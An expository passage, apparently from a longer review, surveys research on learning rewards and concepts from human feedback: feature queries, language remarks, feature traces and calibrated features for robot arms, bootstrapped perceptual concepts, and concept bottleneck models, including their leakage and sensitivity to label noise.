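People may not mention features that mattered a little, which can lead the learner to record the wrong winner. Suppose colour gives mushroom A a lead of 2 points, and smell and texture add 1.5 points each. Someone might reasonably say "I chose it for the colour". If the learner then swaps the two mushrooms' smell and texture, A is behind by 1 point (2 − 3 = −1), but the learner still records A as the winner. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, without assuming that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere. This doesn't prevent the error in the example.

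Their first simulations couldn't produce this error, because the simulated people named exactly the features that affected the reward. Combining feature preferences with the swaps needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A second test used real people's descriptions of preferences between flights, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The method again learned faster than plain comparisons, so it can work even when people's descriptions are somewhat untidy.

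For the mushrooms, Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12. The first group only compared whole mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third also described the important features. Models trained on the third group's answers learned best. The second group found it harder to describe their preferences than the first, were more frustrated and took longer. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures.

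With 12 people per group, a test like this would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so it can't establish that naming the important features took no extra effort. The pattern is also strange. As Peng and colleagues describe the study, the third group compared every feature and also wrote descriptions, so it did more work than the second group but reported less trouble. Thinking about the important features may have made the other questions easier, or the third group may have contained more patient people.

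The researchers gave participants a reward function, which listed how many points each feature was worth, and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it rather than use their own preferences. This lets the researchers check the answers against known weights. It shows that people can report reasons that are written in front of them, which is much easier than working out why they like something. People may not know their own reasons.

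### Saying what to change

The formulas so far assume that the reward is a sum over named features. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) instead use reasons to train a neural network in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. People choose between two paths for an off-road robot and give their reasons by ticking tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network learns to predict both the choice and the tags from the same internal numbers, using answers to 350 queries. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses choices with stated reasons.

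In the network, a tag affects the reward less directly than a named feature does in Basu's model. Learning to predict "safe clearance" makes the network more likely to represent clearance, but the part that computes the reward may not use it. The robot trained with the extra human reward reached its goal without a collision 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for one trained on the task reward alone. The second robot had no human feedback, so the difference doesn't show what the tags contributed.

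Another option is to drop the comparison and let people say what they would change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one clip of a robot arm in a toy kitchen and types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Before anyone uses it, the system trains on pairs of clips, each pair labelled with a sentence describing how the clips differ. It learns to represent clips as points in a space and sentences as directions between them, so that "move faster" points from slower clips towards faster ones.

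When a user remarks on a clip, the system starts at the point that represents the clip and moves in the direction of the remark. The new point represents an imaginary improved clip, and the system records that the user prefers it to the original. The system draws a second conclusion from the user's choice of remark, much as Peng and colleagues draw one from silence. Because the user could have commented on anything but chose the stove, the system assumes that moving away from the stove would improve the clip more than following some other remark would. In simulation, learning from both conclusions worked better than learning from either alone.

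Ten people tried this method and ordinary comparisons on a real robot, with 20 queries for each. Typing a remark took 11.3% less time per query than comparing clips, mainly because people watched one clip instead of two and didn't have to decide between similar ones. They also rated the behaviour the robot learned from remarks higher. However, eight of the ten called comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of remarks.

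The system can only use remarks that resemble its training sentences, even though people may seem free to say anything. For the real robot, the researchers generated these sentences from three aspects of the task: the arm's speed, its distance from a pan, and how well it picked up a spoon. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that everyday comments can be vaguer, such as "Be careful around that stove", which could mean that the robot should slow down or that it should keep its distance.

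### When the robot names the feature

A learner that can identify which feature it is unsure about can tell the person, instead of waiting for them to mention it. Merker, Walker and Bobu studied this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), using demonstrations in which a person guides a robot arm through a task by hand. Features the person attends to usually stay nearly constant across demonstrations, while neglected ones vary widely. Wide variation can mean that the person doesn't care about a feature or that they had too much else to think about. The robot therefore tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

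Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The researchers told them all four goals in advance, including keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. Each person gave further demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. In the study, the robot always named the right feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the explanation and worsened by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

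Much of that gain depended on how the learner used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it treated them mainly as evidence about the named feature and relied on the earlier demonstrations for the other features. When the researchers removed this weighting, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. When they applied it to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, since otherwise the robot can't know what the person was attending to. People reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. But they didn't find the explanations less tiring, and only five of the twelve preferred them. Another five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, one of whom said it was easier to correct an existing path slightly.

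In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons. Before the robot shows its two paths, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, resets its beliefs about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulation, starting from these corrected beliefs beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a study with real users, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more.

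This method lets the learner identify which feature decided a preference without asking, but only if people follow the instruction. The model multiplies each feature's contribution by an attention value, and after an explanation it sets that value to zero for every feature the robot didn't name. Suppose path A stays further from a bystander than path B but tilts the coffee mug. If a user is told to think only about distance but chooses path B because of the coffee, the learner will infer that the user wants the robot closer to people. Paths that differed only in distance would avoid this error, but the rule for choosing questions doesn't favor them because it assumes that the tilt has no effect on the answer.

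## Teaching a concept the learner lacks

A passenger can name speed as the deciding feature only because the car's software already measures speed. Feature queries don't help when people care about something the machine can't compute. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a desk and its owner wants the arm to stay away from a laptop. If the robot has no feature for closeness to the laptop, it can't give that closeness any weight, however clearly the owner explains what matters.

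The robot usually has the necessary data in a raw form. The arm in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* receives 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and closeness to the laptop depends on only a few of them. It lacks the formula for calculating closeness from those numbers. Teaching it the formula by having people score thousands of positions between 0 and 1 would be a lot of work, and people are unreliable at giving exact numbers for such things.

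### Guiding the arm away from the laptop

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed a different kind of answer, called a feature trace. The person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where closeness is greatest, and guides it outwards by hand until it is far enough away. The robot records the states along the way and assumes that closeness never rises from one to the next.

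Every earlier state should then have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 20 states gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, with values of the feature in place of scores for whole cases. All 190 pairs follow from the 19 pairs of neighbouring states, so they are not separate judgments. A ranking of 20 states carries at most about 61 bits, which is still a lot of information from one movement of the arm.

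The order of states within each trace isn't enough to teach the concept. Suppose a person makes one level trace just above the laptop and another half a metre higher. A feature that also rises with height would fit the order in both. The method therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, and treats every pair of starts and every pair of ends as a tie. As with the ties that Moya and colleagues add to preference data, the loss for each tie is smallest when its two values are equal, so the network learns to ignore height. Ten traces of 20 states give 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 ties. A person who wants to start a trace halfway between the high and low values can indicate this with a percentage.

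The robot also needs to detect when a feature is missing, which it does using people's corrections. When someone pushes the arm, the robot computes the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on its existing features. Suppose its only feature is height above the table, and its owner shoves the arm sideways, away from the laptop, which also lowers it slightly. A gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the shove probably wasn't meant to correct the height. If the actual push and the computed one differ enough, the robot stops and asks for traces.

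It then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push to update that weight. The weight changes in proportion to the difference in the feature's total between the corrected path and the planned one, much as it would after a pairwise comparison of the two.

### One missing feature, or all of them

To test whether traces teach accurate features, the researchers had an expert use them to teach six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 positions sampled from the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. For the hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, the arm learned roughly the right shape but not the details.

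The researchers couldn't get good results when they gave the network both positions and orientations, because the inputs were accidentally correlated. If the cup happens to tilt whenever the arm moves away from the laptop, for example, the traces don't show which of the two the person is teaching. The researchers therefore had to choose in advance which kind of data each feature would use. Chatbot replies pose much the same problem when length and correctness rise together.

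Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features, using ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features were far better than those of an untrained network and not significantly worse than those an expert taught in the same simulator. However, all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, which may be easier than recognising and teaching a concept of one's own.

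A robot can also skip features and learn the reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to find a reward that made the demonstrated paths likely. In three tasks, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The feature-learning method used up to ten traces, and the neural network used up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long as the traces.

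At the 10,000 test positions, the reward learned with traces was closer to the true one for every amount of data. Its error also fell consistently as the number of traces grew, whereas adding demonstrations did not consistently reduce error. The network trained on demonstrations had learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to balance closeness to them against the other feature. It had probably fitted the demonstrated paths too closely, which would explain why it did badly elsewhere. Traces also led to better results when each method was used to plan paths between 100 new pairs of start and end points.

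Traces kept their advantage when the twelve novices taught the missing feature, even though the demonstrations came from an expert on the real arm. When the robot started with no features and an expert taught them, it did better than the network if the reward combined two or three features, and planned equally good paths if only height mattered. When the novices taught the features instead, there was no reliable difference between the robot and the network. The researchers attribute this to the novices' use of a mouse, which is plausible, but several slightly wrong features could also add up to a badly wrong reward.

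The true reward in all of these tasks was a weighted sum of known and taught features. The trace method had that form built in, whereas the network had to learn it, so the comparison probably makes traces look better than they are. The tasks also involved only features with a clear high and low end. A person may not know where to start a trace for a concept as abstract as comfort.

### When the stove is off

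Even an accurate feature may matter at one moment and not at the next. For example, a robot should keep its distance from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out that the person prefers safety over speed to the same degree in both cases, so they keep the weights fixed and adjust the feature.

The person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects the feature, or that they are equal. The answers train a network that takes the original feature and the rest of the scene as input and outputs a calibrated value between 0 and 1. The loss is almost the same as for traces, with ties included. The reward is then a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

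Suppose the feature for distance from the stove has a weight of 2. When the stove is cold, the feature's calibrated value is 1 at any distance, so it adds 2 points everywhere and can't affect the choice between positions. When the stove is hot, the value might be 0.2 nearby and 1 far away. The distant position then scores 1.6 points higher, which gives an 83% chance that the person prefers it. A learner with an uncalibrated feature and a fixed weight would treat hot and cold stoves alike.

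The researchers tested this with simulated people and three simulated tasks, in which an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The weight of the block, the fullness of the cup, the sharpness of the utensil and the heat of the stove affected how much other features mattered. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from preferences between whole situations. They used between one and 50 different training rewards and the same total number of answers.

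Each method then had to learn ten new rewards. With five to ten preferences for each reward, calibrated features predicted choices up to 15% more accurately than the best alternative, and they needed about a tenth as many preferences to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. In the tests where only one did, the researchers told their method which one it was and spent every calibration question on it. A real user would also have to know which feature depended on context.

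Twelve people also taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and how far to stay from a stove, answering 100 questions for each. They then rated the features without knowing which version was which, and rated those calibrated with 25, 50 or 100 answers higher than the original. Ratings levelled off after about 50 answers. The participants were judging pictures of the learned relationship. The study didn't include the other learning methods, so the evidence that calibration beats them comes only from simulation.

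The twelve people disagreed about how sharpness should affect distance from a person. Six had broadly the same idea, while the other six had five different ideas among them. Pooling their answers would have produced a feature that suited only some of them.

In simulations of the paper's main example, the method also sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The stove's heat varied continuously, so random pairs of situations rarely included one where it was completely off. The failure didn't occur in the study with people, who chose among a few fixed levels. Choosing the questions more carefully might fix the problem.

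### From exact positions to camera data

Traces and calibrated features both assume the robot knows exactly where everything is. A robot in a real kitchen has to work from its sensors, which often produce a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces of objects. Learning what "upright" means directly from point clouds can take thousands of labelled examples, far more than one user is likely to provide.

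In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) get around this with a simulator, which contains the exact position and size of every object. They call this privileged information because the robot has it only during training. The robot first learns a simple version of the concept from this information and a few hundred human answers. The simple version then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a second network learns from these labels to recognise the concept in point clouds.

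They tried this on nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above", "upright" and "in front of". In most cases, the final network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 answers, where guessing would get 50%. A network trained on the same number of answers without the intermediate step reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts. On the other six, which depend on the shape of the object, it did no better than guessing. The bootstrapped concepts also worked on a real robot arm with a camera, although the arm sometimes knocked the object it was moving into the one it was supposed to put it next to.

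The robot could ask three types of question. In a label query, it creates a scene and asks whether the concept applies. In a demonstration query, the person arranges the objects and supplies the label. A feature query here is a question about what the concept depends on, for example "Does the size of the objects matter?" If the answer is no, the robot removes size from the inputs to the simple version. Three feature queries sped up learning considerably for all nine concepts.

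Demonstrations taught more per answer than labels for random scenes, mainly because random scenes rarely contain positive examples. For seven of the concepts, random scenes averaged only eight positives for every 100 negatives, whereas a person arranging objects can provide equal numbers. But an expert user needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and only two minutes to label 100. In an earlier version of the paper, Bobu and colleagues report that the robot needed about 200 demonstrations to reach 80% accuracy. At those speeds, the demonstrations would take 20 minutes, compared with ten minutes for the 500 labels once the robot chose its scenes well.

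The robot used three methods to choose scenes for people to label. It picked some at random, to explore new possibilities. For "confusion" queries, it searched for a scene that its current version of the concept scored at exactly 0.5. It also made small changes to scenes that people had already given the rarer label. No single method was best for every concept, but a mixture of all three generally worked well.

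All of these answers came from a simulation of a person who knew the true concept. In further tests, the method tolerated random errors in up to about 10% of the answers, but not in 25%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people are most likely to make them on scenes near the boundary of a concept, which are the scenes that confusion queries are meant to find.

### The blur between a 5 and a 7

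Computer scientists faced this problem decades earlier. In 1988, Dana Angluin studied membership queries, in which the learner chooses a case and asks whether it falls under the concept. Freund, Seung and colleagues note that a learner using these queries can learn some logical formulas and simple automata that it can't learn efficiently from random examples.

A robot can learn a concept from far fewer questions if it chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose it needs to find the distance at which two objects stop being "near", and the answer is somewhere between zero and one metre. It can ask about 50 centimetres, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and halve the remaining range each time. Ten questions locate the boundary to within a millimetre. With randomly chosen distances, it would need on the order of a thousand.

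Binary search only works if every answer is right. One mistake sends the search into the wrong half, and later questions can't correct it. Each question is also closer to the boundary than most random ones would be, so the person soon has to say whether 30 centimetres counts as near and 31 does not.

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits using an algorithm of Baum's. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts that the algorithm typically generated something like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers when asked about these images, and the attempt failed.

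The images in these questions were unnatural, so people had no experience judging them. They were also borderline cases, and psychologists have found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Showing real images would solve only the first problem.

Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know". If nobody can tell whether a blurry digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it, so the concept it learns only has to be right about the other cases. They proved that a learner can still learn certain kinds of logical formula efficiently if not too many questions go unanswered, even when an opponent chooses which ones.

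Wrong answers can hinder learning much more than missing ones. Angluin and colleagues constructed a class of concepts for which the number of questions needed grows far faster when the teacher may lie than when the teacher may only decline to answer. Asking again doesn't help in their model, because the teacher always repeats the same answer. Their result supports letting people skip a question, as Basu and colleagues did with their feature queries.

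People who decline to answer may also become able to answer later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016) analyses learners whose teachers abstain on hard cases until they have seen enough of them to decide. Active learning still works under this assumption, but it takes more questions, and how many more depends on when the teacher becomes able to decide.

### A classifier for one person's concept

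The usual way to avoid unnatural questions is to base the questions on real cases from a large collection. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, uses this approach to let people build image classifiers for their own concepts. One example is "gourmet tuna", which a sushi chef and a graduate student may understand very differently.

The user types a few phrases that describe the concept and a few that describe what it excludes, such as "canned tuna". The system finds matching pictures among 100 million from the web, and the user marks 100 of them as positive or negative. These labels train a small network on top of a large pretrained image model. In each of five further rounds, the system picks the 100 pictures for which the network's predictions are least certain from a pool of ten million, the user labels them, and the system retrains the network.

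Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept. They took a median of 1.7 seconds to label each picture, so real borderline pictures don't seem to have confused them, though fast answers may still be inconsistent. The whole process took 24 minutes on average, including time spent waiting for the system. The researchers compared the results with a classifier that scored each picture only by how well it matched the concept's name. The users' classifiers were at least 3% better after five minutes of labelling and 16% better at the end, on a measure that combines how many of the right pictures a classifier finds with how few wrong ones it includes.

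The researchers also asked crowd workers to label pictures for the same concepts, using instructions in which the users had described the difficult cases. On the seven hardest concepts, 600 labels from the user produced a better classifier than 3,000 from the crowd. The researchers judged both classifiers against the user's own labels, which gave the user an advantage. That is a reasonable test for a personal concept, but the crowd's worse result doesn't mean that the workers labelled carelessly. For a concept like harm, where a company needs one standard for everyone, it would be less clear whose labels should count.

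Agile Modeling assumes that users know what they mean from the start. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts and found that people often begin with a vague idea and refine it by looking at borderline cases. Their system guides users through this process. For a concept such as "healthy food", a language model suggests narrower concepts to include or exclude, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food, and the user decides on each with the help of example pictures.

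A language model then looks for gaps in the definition, and the system shows the user groups of real pictures that test one uncertainty at a time, such as salads with creamy dressing. The system doesn't select pictures by the classifier's confidence, because the classifier is now a large model that reads a written definition, and such models may have high confidence in cases that people find ambiguous and low confidence in obvious ones. The user labels the pictures and explains any disagreement with the classifier, for example that a light drizzle of dressing would have been fine. The system proposes several revised definitions and keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far.

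In 18 90-minute sessions with non-experts, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores 10.5% higher than a model without a refined definition, 7.5% higher than a method in which a language model broke down the concept by itself, and just over 3% higher than when people refined their definitions by hand. Participants also said they understood their concepts more clearly and found the work less demanding.

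For Lang and Baum, an inconsistent answer about a borderline case was an error that ruined the training. Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the person hasn't decided yet, and use the case to help them decide. This makes it harder to say what counts as learning the concept correctly. Someone who had never thought about salad dressing may adopt a distinction because the system suggested it, and the classifier's labels will then match theirs partly because the system helped form their opinion.

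## Labelling concepts inside a model

Someone who teaches a machine a concept usually wants the machine's verdicts to depend on that concept. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, even when the machine also learns to predict the concept, as Nayak and colleagues' robot did. A concept bottleneck model does guarantee it, because one part takes a case and predicts a value for each named concept, and a second part computes the verdict from those values alone.

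Researchers had built models like this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a small change to an ordinary network. The researchers resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a loss that pushed each unit to match its concept. Training requires cases labelled with both concepts and verdicts, but the finished model needs only the case.

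### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, the first part learns to get from cases to concept labels, the second learns to get from the true concept labels to verdicts, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the first part learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first part's predictions, so it can adapt to their errors. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

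loss = (loss on the verdict) + λ × (sum of the losses on the concepts)

A very large λ makes this equivalent to sequential training. If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network.

They tried all three on two tasks. In the first, the model graded osteoarthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identified 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

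| Model | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version did as well with about a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the birds the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. The difference may be due to the tasks, since radiologists use those ten concepts to decide the grade.

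Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which concepts depend linearly on the input and verdicts depend linearly on the concepts. Both models make some extra error because their training data is finite. For a large training set, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's extra error to the ordinary model's is at most

((k/d) × σ²(verdict) + σ²(concept)) / (σ²(verdict) + σ²(concept))

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and each σ² is the variance of the noise. With 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is at most 0.21 if the verdicts have four times the noise variance of the concepts, and 0.80 if the concepts have four times that of the verdicts. Labelling concepts therefore helps most when there are few of them and their labels are cleaner than the verdicts. The doctors in Krichevsky and colleagues' drug study were in the opposite situation, as they agreed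 much better on which reply was better than on whether a reply contained false information.

The bird labels were noisy too. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds labelled each photo, and some workers called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. For each label, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote across the photos of a species and applied the result to all of them. The 112 labels on each photo therefore describe one of 200 species rather than the individual bird. This method couldn't clean up labels for the honesty of chatbot replies, because replies don't fall into groups whose members can be assumed to share the same label.

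### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who sees that the model has given a concept the wrong value can correct it, and the model recomputes the verdict. For example, a bottleneck might score medical replies as 3 × accuracy + 0.5 × treatment. If it wrongly gives the antibiotic reply an accuracy of 1, that reply scores 3.5 and beats the guideline reply, which scores 3. A doctor who changes the accuracy to 0 lowers the score to 0.5 without retraining the model or giving a verdict.

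Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, the error didn't fall much until several groups of concepts were corrected, partly because the simulation chose the groups at random. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others on the X-rays without corrections, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true labels. Corrections also helped it more than they helped the other two on the birds.

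Corrections can also make predictions worse. When the researchers trained a joint bottleneck on the X-rays with a λ of only 0.01, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second part had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

These simulations assume a person who never makes a mistake and has unlimited time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial test data for bottleneck models, deals with the second assumption by limiting how many concepts the user may correct. It defines the benefit of the corrections as the resulting change in accuracy.

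### Birds in coffee shops

Concept labels might also stop a model from relying on accidental features, such as the length of a reply. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own kind of background. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. For the test, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

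The ordinary network named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the three bottlenecks. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in the training photos, and no single background predicted the concept well. The bottlenecks still made at least twice as many errors as they did on ordinary photos, so the concept labels reduced the reliance on backgrounds without removing it.

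Koh and colleagues warn that other concepts might not help at all. For example, if every correct reply in the training data were long, length would predict both the label "correct" and the verdict, and a bottleneck could learn to measure length where it is meant to measure correctness.

### Information hidden in the decimals

A bottleneck is meant to make a model's scores explainable, so that if a reply scored well because of its high accuracy value, we can conclude that the model rewarded accuracy. But most bottlenecks pass on a probability or an unbounded score, which can carry more information than a yes or no. If longer accurate replies always get higher accuracy values than shorter ones, such as 0.99 rather than 0.95, the second part of the model can infer length from the accuracy value. Researchers call this leakage.

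*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the verdict from leaked information about other concepts. Leakage occurs in joint training because the loss on the verdict falls whenever the concept values carry any information that helps predict it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) suggests training the first part of the model without reference to the verdict.

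Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this isn't enough. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a model given only the true answers would be right half the time. They trained the concept part first, then the part that predicts odd or even, which still reached 69% accuracy. The value for "is it a 4?" depends on how close an image is to counting as a 4. A 9 is presumably closer than a 0, and such differences gave clues about which digit it was.

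Rounding every value to yes or no would have removed these clues. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats a bottleneck as free of leakage by definition if its values are rounded and its first part is trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Ten yes/no values have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to distinguish many kinds of case.

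Leakage tends to make the verdicts more accurate, so checking their accuracy won't reveal it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025) look for it by training a simple classifier on only the concepts that have least to do with the verdict. If the predicted values of those concepts give better verdicts than their true values, the predicted values must contain other information. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that has to tell men from women uses the value for "young" to record the name of a basketball team in the picture.

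The mismatch between a concept's name and what the model learned can be large. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested a bird classifier that had learned its concepts from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They scored each concept by AUC, the chance that a photo with the concept gets a higher value than a photo without it. The average was 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet the classifier's F1 score for species was 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a bottleneck trained on all the human labels. Its units evidently carried a lot of information about birds, but little of it matched their names.

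### When the list is too short

Leakage often happens because a concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the verdict was yes if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the verdict, but half the time they disagree and the verdict depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third concept in the values of the other two.

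Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this leakage is often desirable. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list gives worse verdicts. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck named the right species 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time.

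The model may use only the unnamed units, so that correcting a named concept has no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an extra training loss that penalizes wrong verdicts when the true labels replace the model's concept values. With a large weight on this loss, corrections worked again. The named concepts also kept their role. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five most influential units were the same as in the independent bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5.

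This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but it is less reassuring for a reward model. The 500 unnamed units can make up for a missing concept, but they can also encode length, flattery or anything else that predicts which reply raters choose. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a real concern but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general. That is true, but one of the main reasons to give a reward model a bottleneck is to find out what it rewards.

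### Ten concepts, each 95% right

Errors in a bottleneck's concepts also affect its verdicts. If a verdict depends on ten concepts, each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

By the same calculation, a bird classifier with 112 concepts that are each right 96.5% of the time would get all of them right in only 2% of photos. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with that concept accuracy, and it named the right species 74.3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult photos, leaving more of the others free of error. The concepts also overlap, so the classifier can still identify a species when some of its concepts are wrong.

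Redundancy can help. If three concepts measure nearly the same thing and the model uses the majority, the majority is right 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3% of the time. With three versions of each of the ten concepts, all ten majorities are right 93% of the time instead of 60%, but this requires three times as many labels. The calculation again assumes independent errors, which is optimistic for overlapping concepts. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will make the same mistake when labelling "accurate", "truthful" and "free of false claims".

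Park and colleagues then tested what happens when the training labels are wrong. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, for both the birds and a set of animal photos.

| Concept labels flipped | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: right species | Birds: right species after correcting every concept | Animals: right species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
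| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the birds' concept labels lowered performance by 16.6 percentage points. Flipping species labels as well made little further difference, so the concept label errors caused most of the drop.

The verdicts became nearly worthless even though concept accuracy fell by only 11 points. Overall accuracy can stay high because most birds lack most of the concepts. According to Debole and colleagues, only about 20% of the bird labels are positive, so a model that marked every concept as absent would be right about 80% of the time. The errors were also concentrated. With 40% of labels flipped, about a quarter of the concepts had an average accuracy of 39.6%, while the rest stayed at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all belonged to the low-accuracy group.

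Correcting concepts by hand afterwards can't fully repair the model, because the second part has also learned the wrong connections between concepts and species. A training method that makes models less sensitive to small changes helped a little, adding four points with 20% of labels flipped and one point with 40%. Park and colleagues recommend first correcting the concepts the model is least certain about, since these are often the fragile ones.

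Real mistakes could do more or less damage than random flips. If each species has many photos, another majority vote would cancel most of the flips, but voting doesn't help when people misread a concept in the same way.

### Labels from machines

The biggest change since 2020 is where the concept labels come from. Experts are expensive, so many newer concept bottleneck models get their labels from models that relate images to text. Debole and colleagues found in 2025 that these labels can differ considerably from expert ones, and that accurate final predictions are a poor guide to the quality of the concepts.

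Their 2026 method uses a few expert labels to correct this. An existing image model places similar pictures close together, and the method spreads the experts' labels from 340 pictures to their neighbours. It also identifies the concepts whose labels are least certain, so that experts can label those first. On the birds, the better of two versions had an F1 score of 0.89 for concepts, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 for three methods that used only machine labels. On medical images of skin lesions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.42. A small amount of expert labelling therefore improved the scores considerably, though the better bird result also depended partly on the choice of image model, since the version with a different model scored 0.82.

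Others have put the bottleneck inside a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the concepts' contributions to an output add together, so an engineer can calculate each one.

### A reward model with ten named scores

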